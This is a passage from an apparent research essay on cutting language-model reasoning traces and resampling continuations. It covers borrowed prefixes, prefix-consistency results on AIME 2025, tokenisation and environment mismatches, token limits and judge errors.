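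Their strongest evidence comes from giving one model part of another's reasoning. In one test, a weaker model, Qwen3-0.6B, received partial traces from Qwen3-32B or GPT-OSS-20B. With as little as 20% of a trace, it began to solve competition problems it had previously failed. Traces from Qwen3-32B helped more, but those from GPT-OSS-20B also helped, despite their different style. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B also improved when given the beginning of a solution written by Qwen3-235B.

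A model's own prefixes can't raise its average success rate, but a stronger model's can, because the weaker model would hardly ever write them. The improvement must therefore come from something in the borrowed text, though it is less clear what. A fifth of a long trace can be thousands of tokens and may already state the answer, and the Qwen3-235B solutions were clean summaries written after the model had finished thinking. Removing every prefix that states the answer would show how much of the gain comes from useful intermediate steps.

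Another kind of evidence comes from a method for choosing between several answers. Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, cut finished traces, drew a new continuation, and checked whether it gave the original answer again. The results for GPT-OSS-20B on AIME 2025, a maths competition, were:

| Share of the trace kept | Correct answers that came back | Wrong answers that came back |
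|---|---|---|
| 25% | 73.0% | 17.1% |
| 50% | 78.6% | 28.6% |
| 75% | 87.8% | 42.6% |

Iwase and colleagues use the gap between the two columns as a sign of correctness, and they compare attempts only within the same problem. Much of the gap could still exist without any prefix. If a model gives the right answer in 80% of runs and the same wrong answer in the other 20%, a fresh run with no prefix repeats a right answer 80% of the time and a wrong one 20%. Under their scoring, this alone would give an AUROC of 0.80.

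The change down each column is better evidence about prefixes. How common an answer is doesn't depend on where the researchers cut the trace, but wrong answers came back more than twice as often when they kept three-quarters of it as when they kept one quarter. The longer prefixes must have contained something that led the model back to the same mistake.

### Errors in replaying a trace

A curve can also move because the model isn't really continuing the original run. This can happen when the run is converted between text and tokens, because the same text can correspond to several token sequences, and the model assigns different probabilities to what follows each one.

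Cutting in the middle of a word makes this likely. *TokTier* (2026) gives the example of "pipeline", which is one token for Llama-3.1-8B but becomes two if the text is split after "pipe". *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) describes a prompt that ends in "Hello wor". A person expects "ld" next, but "world" is normally a single token in the model's training data, so "wor" followed by "ld" is rare there. A prefix that ends in a space can cause the same problem, since many tokenisers attach the space to the following word.

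If the original tokens are lost, token healing can help. *Are you going to finish that?* (2026) explains that this method removes one or more tokens from the end of the prefix and requires the new text to begin with the removed characters. It is better to save the token IDs during the original run and cut between them, which also lets a researcher check whether converting the text back to tokens gives the same sequence.

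Mismatches are rare when nobody cuts inside a word. Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, converted sampled outputs to text and back, which changed up to 5.2% of the outputs but at most 0.08% of the tokens. The risk is greater for agents because their software often rebuilds the conversation from stored messages. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) describes models that sometimes write a control marker in the wrong place. The software then stores the marker as text, and on the next step the model receives it as several ordinary tokens instead of one special token.

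Different sampling settings are another possible cause. Temperature, top-p, prompt template, numerical precision and model version must all match between the original runs and the continuations. A good overall check is to sample many base traces, cut them all at the same token position, and draw one continuation from each, keeping the original result for any trace that has already finished. The original runs and the continuations should then succeed equally often, apart from chance.

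Iwase and colleagues made a similar comparison for 20 combinations of model and test. In most of them, the new answers were correct about as often as the originals, but the rates differed significantly in five. The largest gap was for a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model on AIME 2025, where 90% of the original answers and 77% of the new ones were correct. The rates don't have to match exactly, because the researchers cut each trace at three-quarters of its final length, which is known only once the trace is finished. But a 13-point gap is still large enough to justify checking the settings and token limits.

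For agents, the environment has to match as well. If an agent sent an email before the cut and the researcher doesn't reset the mailbox, later continuations may find messages from earlier ones. Websites and clocks also change between runs. The researcher can check for a match by restoring the starting state, repeating the recorded actions up to the cut, and confirming that every tool returns the same result as before.

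Continuations that reach the token limit should be counted separately. Suppose 60 of 100 are correct, 20 are wrong and 20 run out of tokens. Counting the unfinished ones as failures gives 60%, and dropping them gives 75%, but with more tokens the rate could be anywhere from 60% to 80%. Researchers should report the unfinished share at every cut and repeat some cuts with a higher limit. In one test by Zhou and colleagues, raising the limit from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens reduced the share of unfinished traces from 44% to 11%.

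The labels may also be wrong. Iwase and colleagues first had each model judge whether its own answers matched the correct ones, then repeated the scoring with Claude Sonnet 4.6. For the Nemotron model on a set of science problems, the change of judge raised their method's AUROC from 0.631 to 0.733 on the same answers. It did not alter whether their method beat the best alternative in any of the 12 combinations they rescored. An outcome curve could be more sensitive to the choice of judge, because a judge that makes more mistakes on continuations from early cuts than from late ones would create a slope where none exists. Researchers can check for this by labeling samples from several cuts with a second judge and reading the disagreements by hand.
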